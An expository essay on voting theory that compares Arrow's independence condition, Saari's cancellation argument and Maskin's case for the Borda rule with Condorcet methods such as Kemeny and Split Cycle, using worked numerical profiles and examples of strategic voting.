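In 1950 Kenneth Arrow asked whether any method could turn every profile into a ranking of the alternatives, with ties allowed, while meeting a few modest conditions. In Maskin's statement there are four:

- *Unrestricted domain*: the method works for every possible profile.
- *Pareto principle*: if everyone prefers A to B, the outcome ranks A above B.
- *Nondictatorship*: no single voter's preferences always prevail.
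- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the outcome between A and B depends only on how each voter ranks A against B.

Arrow proved that no method meets all four when there are three or more alternatives.

The usual case for independence is that it prevents spoilers. Maskin adapts an example from the 2016 Republican presidential primaries. Of every 100 voters, 40 rank Trump first, Kasich second and Rubio third; 25 rank Rubio, Kasich, Trump; and 35 rank Kasich, Trump, Rubio. Trump wins the plurality vote with 40, although 60 voters prefer Kasich to him. If the 25 moved Rubio to last place, Kasich would win with 60. No voter's preference between Kasich and Trump has changed, so a method that satisfies independence would have to rank the two in the same order in both cases.

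A weaker version of Arrow's theorem follows from one balanced cycle. Suppose that a method treats voters alike and candidates alike, and that a tie breaks in favour of a candidate who gains support. Suppose also that one-third of the voters rank the candidates ABC, one-third BCA and one-third CAB. By Maskin's renaming argument, the outcome is a tie. Two-thirds of these voters prefer A to B, so by independence A and B must tie whenever exactly two-thirds prefer A to B. By exchanging the two names, they must also tie whenever exactly one-third prefer A to B. A's support against B could then double without breaking the tie, which contradicts the assumption that gaining support breaks a tie.

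Pairwise majority voting satisfies independence but sometimes produces a cycle instead of a ranking, while the Borda rule always produces a ranking but violates independence.

### Removing the Condorcet part

Saari responds that Arrow's conflict comes entirely from the Condorcet part. He proves that on the set of all profiles without a Condorcet part, the pairwise majority, Borda, Copeland and Kemeny rules all satisfy independence, the Pareto principle and equal treatment of voters. The pairwise outcomes of these profiles lie in the transitivity plane, where all four rules return the majority ranking. Borda is the only positional rule that satisfies all three conditions on this set, because the Reversal part still affects the scores of the others.

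This theorem correctly locates the source of cycles among three candidates, but it avoids Arrow's result by giving up unrestricted domain. A profile has no Condorcet part only if the number of voters with the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB equals the number with the other three. An electorate that is unanimous or has an odd number of voters cannot meet this condition. Saari correctly points out that profiles with no Condorcet part fill five dimensions, while those that satisfy Black's single-peaked condition fill four. But Black's condition limits the rankings each voter may hold, whereas the absence of a Condorcet part depends on how all the ballots balance, so no individual ballot can satisfy or violate it.

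One could instead accept every profile and subtract its Condorcet part before comparing the candidates. This is the Borda rule, and it violates independence on the original ballots. Maskin gives an example with 100 voters, of whom 45 rank the candidates ACB and 55 rank them BAC. The Borda scores are 145 for A, 110 for B and 45 for C. If the 45 voters switch to ABC, the scores become 145, 155 and 0, and B overtakes A. B beats A by 55 to 45 in both profiles, but subtracting the Condorcet part turns A's ten-vote defeat into a victory by 23⅓ votes in the first and a defeat by 6⅔ votes in the second. The correction depends on where the 45 voters rank C, and independence excludes that information.

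Saari doesn't regard this as a defect. In *Connecting Arrow's Theorem, voting theory, and the traveling salesperson problem* he states that a method satisfies independence exactly when it consists of separate paired comparisons. On this view, a method that fails the condition is just a different kind of method, and Arrow's theorem is about the problems with paired comparisons. This is a fair description of what the theorem covers, but it doesn't help someone who wanted independence as a protection against spoilers.

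### Maskin's weaker independence

Marginal Revolution reported in January 2025 that opinion had swung towards the Borda rule in recent years. Maskin's theorem supports the rule without assuming that trios cancel. He replaces Arrow's condition with *modified independence*, under which the outcome between A and B may depend only on how each voter orders them and how many candidates the voter places between them.

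His reason is that the number of candidates a voter ranks between two others is evidence of how strongly the voter prefers one to the other. Suppose an observer knows that a voter values the three candidates at 10, 6 and 1, but not which value belongs to whom. If the ranking is ACB, A is worth 9 more than B. If it is ABC, A is worth 4 more, and if it is CAB, 5 more. The gap is larger with C in the middle whatever the three values are, so it is also larger on average, provided the observer has no prior reason to match particular values with particular candidates.

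Under this condition, a balanced cycle no longer leads to a contradiction. In the trio ABC, BCA and CAB, two voters put A one place above B and one puts B two places above A. Since the three candidates must tie in this trio, A and B must also tie in any electorate where two-thirds of the voters put A one place above B and one-third put B two places above A. If only these three rankings occur, A finishes above B exactly when more than two-thirds of the voters prefer A, which is the Borda result.

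Maskin proves that the Borda rule is the only continuous method that satisfies unrestricted domain (it must work for all profiles), modified independence, equal treatment of voters and of candidates, positive responsiveness and ranking consistency. Positive responsiveness means that rising on ballots never hurts a candidate and breaks a tie in her favour. Ranking consistency means that if separate groups of voters produce the same ranking without ties, the candidate at the top of it also comes first when the groups are combined. Nearly all standard methods meet all the other conditions, so the case for Borda depends on modified independence.

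The Kemeny rule, for example, fails this condition. It returns ABC for the 19-voter profile (6, 0, 5, 0, 5, 3). If two voters change from ABC to CAB, the profile becomes (4, 0, 7, 0, 5, 3). A still beats B by 11 to 8, and no voter has changed the order of A and B or the number of candidates between them. But C now beats A by 12 to 7 and B beats C by 12 to 7, so A's victory over B is the narrowest in the cycle. The Kemeny rule reverses it and returns BCA.

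Maskin's argument from intensity is weaker than his theorem. The argument shows that a two-place gap is larger on average than a one-place gap, but not that it is twice as large or that different voters' gaps are comparable. Maskin says that these comparisons follow only from the conditions taken together. The assumption that candidates are interchangeable is also more plausible when drafting a constitution than once the candidates are known.

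Later work has tested how many of the conditions are necessary. *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (Gendler 2024) constructs methods for three candidates that meet modified independence, equal treatment and positive responsiveness but differ greatly from the Borda count. A simpler rule of Gendler's, which Maskin describes, satisfies all the conditions except ranking consistency. It computes Borda scores separately for voters in each of the two cycles (ABC, BCA and CAB in one, the other three rankings in the other), then weights each group by six plus its share of the electorate.

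Under that rule a balanced cycle need not cancel. Take 1,000 voters with the profile (235, 200, 0, 250, 65, 250). A leads B by five Borda points, but the rule puts B ahead because the second group is larger. After 21 voters join for each of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, the rule puts A ahead. So for three candidates, cancellation in every profile depends on an assumption about merging groups as well as on modified independence.

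Fewer conditions are needed when there are more than three candidates. *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (2024) proves that, for a finite electorate, only the Borda rule and the rule that always declares a tie satisfy the remaining conditions. Adding the Pareto principle excludes the tie rule. Maskin's own proof assumes a continuum of voters. Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, extend it to finite electorates with a condition that prevents small changes in preferences from having excessive effects.

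Maskin's way of weakening Arrow's independence condition favours Borda, but another way leads to a different rule. Holliday and Pacuit (2020) prove in *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* that only their own method, Split Cycle, meets five widely accepted conditions and one they call Coherent IIA. Split Cycle discards the narrowest majority in each cycle and keeps the others, so A wins among the original 19 voters, as under the Kemeny rule.

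### The claims of a majority

The case for majority rule is strong when there are two alternatives. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that it is then the only rule that treats voters alike, treats alternatives alike and responds positively to support. A primer by the University of Chicago's Center for Effective Government gives three reasons for using Condorcet methods to extend majority rule to three or more alternatives: the majority's choice should prevail, a compromise is better than either of two opposing extremes, and opinions about a minor candidate should not affect a serious contest between two others.

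The drawback of letting trios cancel is clearest when one candidate has an outright majority. Suppose 65 voters rank the candidates ABC and 35 rank them BCA. A has 65% of the first places, but the Borda rule elects B by 135 points to 130.

This electorate of 65 ABC voters and 35 BCA voters contains no balanced cycle to remove, since nobody ranks the candidates CAB. But if balanced trios cancel, adding 35 of them, each made up of one ACB, one CBA and one BAC ballot, should change nothing. The 35 ACB ballots then cancel the 35 BCA ballots, and the 35 CBA ballots cancel 35 of the 65 ABC ballots. That leaves 30 voters with ABC and 35 with BAC, so B wins. Saari recommends both kinds of cancellation, and together they overturn A's 65% majority. His supporters can reply that the 65 voters all put B second and the 35 all put A last, so B is more broadly acceptable. Someone who regards an outright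 majority as decisive will reject one of the cancellations, most obviously that of the trios.

### New candidates and strategic ballots

Adding a candidate can reverse the Borda ranking of two others without changing the majority vote between them. Suppose 55 voters prefer A to B and 45 prefer B to A. A third candidate, C, then enters, and everyone considers C a slightly worse version of B. The ballots become 55 with ABC and 45 with BCA, and B wins the Borda count with 145 points to A's 110 and C's 45. B's party can thus defeat A by nominating someone whom every voter ranks below B.

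Maskin argues that modified independence rules out spoilers, and by his definition it does. A spoiler in his sense takes first places from a similar candidate, which can hurt that candidate under plurality. Here C instead helps a similar candidate by ranking between B and A on 45 ballots, as a similar but inferior candidate can under Borda.

Risse cites a defence by Michael Dummett, who holds that the rule roughly measures strength of preference by counting the options a voter ranks between two others, so new options will inevitably alter the outcome. In his view, calling this a fatal defect assumes that majority preferences should decide. The reply is good when the new option is unrelated to the others, but weaker when C is a near-copy of B, because we then learn almost nothing from C's position about how much the 45 voters dislike A. Dummett himself proposed remedies for this problem.

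Voters can also exploit the Borda count by ranking insincerely. In Condorcet's electorate, if nine of the 30 voters with ABC submit ACB, B's Borda score falls to 100 and A wins with 101. B's supporters can do the same. If all 30 ABC voters move B to last place and all 29 BAC voters move A to last place, the scores are 72 for A, 79 for B and 92 for C. C then wins, although 59 of the 81 voters sincerely rank C last.

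Other rules can be manipulated too, since by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem every non-dictatorial procedure with more than two alternatives is open to manipulation in some setting. Under the Kemeny rule, A wins the sincere vote. If 21 of the 29 BAC voters submit BCA, C beats A by 42 to 39. This creates a cycle in which A's one-vote victory over B is the narrowest, so B wins. The manipulation takes 21 voters, compared with nine under Borda, but one example cannot establish how often either rule is vulnerable. Maskin cites a result of Barbie, Puppe and Tasnádi that, for three candidates, the Borda rule is strategy-proof essentially only when all ballots come from one cycle, such as ABC, BCA and CAB.

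### Two defences of a ranking

Condorcet's side also has an axiomatic defence. Young and Levenglick proved that the Kemeny rule is the only one that satisfies reinforcement for rankings, neutrality and a Condorcet condition. The Condorcet condition preserves part of Arrow's independence, because candidates ranked next to each other in the outcome appear in the order that the majority prefers. In Zwicker's statement, the condition also covers ties: if X and Y tie and are adjacent in a chosen ranking, swapping them gives another chosen ranking.

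Kemeny's rule can meet Young and Levenglick's conditions without letting trios cancel. The Kemeny ranking of the 48 voters who remain from Condorcet's electorate is BAC. The trio with ACB, CBA and BAC has BAC among its Kemeny rankings, so by reinforcement the result is still BAC when that trio is added. The Kemeny rankings of the ten trios with ABC, BCA and CAB are those three rankings. Since BAC is not among them, reinforcement does not restrict the result when these trios join, and the Kemeny ranking of all 81 voters is ABC. Young and Levenglick's theorem is no more neutral on this question than Maskin's, because its Condorcet condition already gives pairwise majorities the authority that Saari disputes.

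Risse also appeals to Condorcet's idea that voters are fallible judges of a correct answer. If each voter is independently right with a probability above one half, the majority's choice between two options becomes almost certain to be right as the electorate grows. H. Peyton Young extended this reasoning to several alternatives. In his model, the Kemeny ranking is the most likely to be correct, and when voters' judgements are only slightly better than chance, the Borda winner is the alternative most likely to be best.

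The 19 voters in a cycle show how much depends on that proviso. Suppose the six possible rankings are equally likely beforehand, and each voter judges each pair correctly with the same probability. The ranking most likely to be correct is ABC. But if voters judge a pair correctly with probability below about 56%, B is the candidate most likely to be best, because BAC and BCA are both fairly likely, whereas ACB is not. Above 56%, A is most likely to be best. A balanced cycle is also evidence in this model, because the voters ABC, BCA and CAB make those three rankings more likely than their reverses, although the candidates remain equally likely to be best.

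Risse's general conclusion, which he calls the *multiplicity thesis*, is that different methods can be reasonable for the same decision. Saari had called Risse's original claims questionable or wrong. Risse (2003), in *Democracy and Social Choice*, answered that Saari had made the errors, in his reasoning about mathematical results and not in the mathematics. The 2005 article identifies two such errors. One is to reject a rule because of a consequence that its supporters would accept, and the other is to reject it for violating an axiom that only its opponents find compelling. By the same standard, Risse says, Condorcet's supporters cannot refute Borda either.

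Saari objects to Risse's use of the word "reasonable". Steven Brams and Remzi Sanver had shown that the outcomes of virtually all voting systems can also arise under approval voting with sincere voters, and Risse welcomed this result as support for his thesis. Saari answers that these outcomes may include the Condorcet loser, and that voters can sincerely elect someone they do not want. A standard that accepts all of these outcomes excludes very little. The objection weakens Risse's appeal to approval voting, but his case for the Kemeny rule rests mainly on arguments from majority rule, compromise and fallible judgement.
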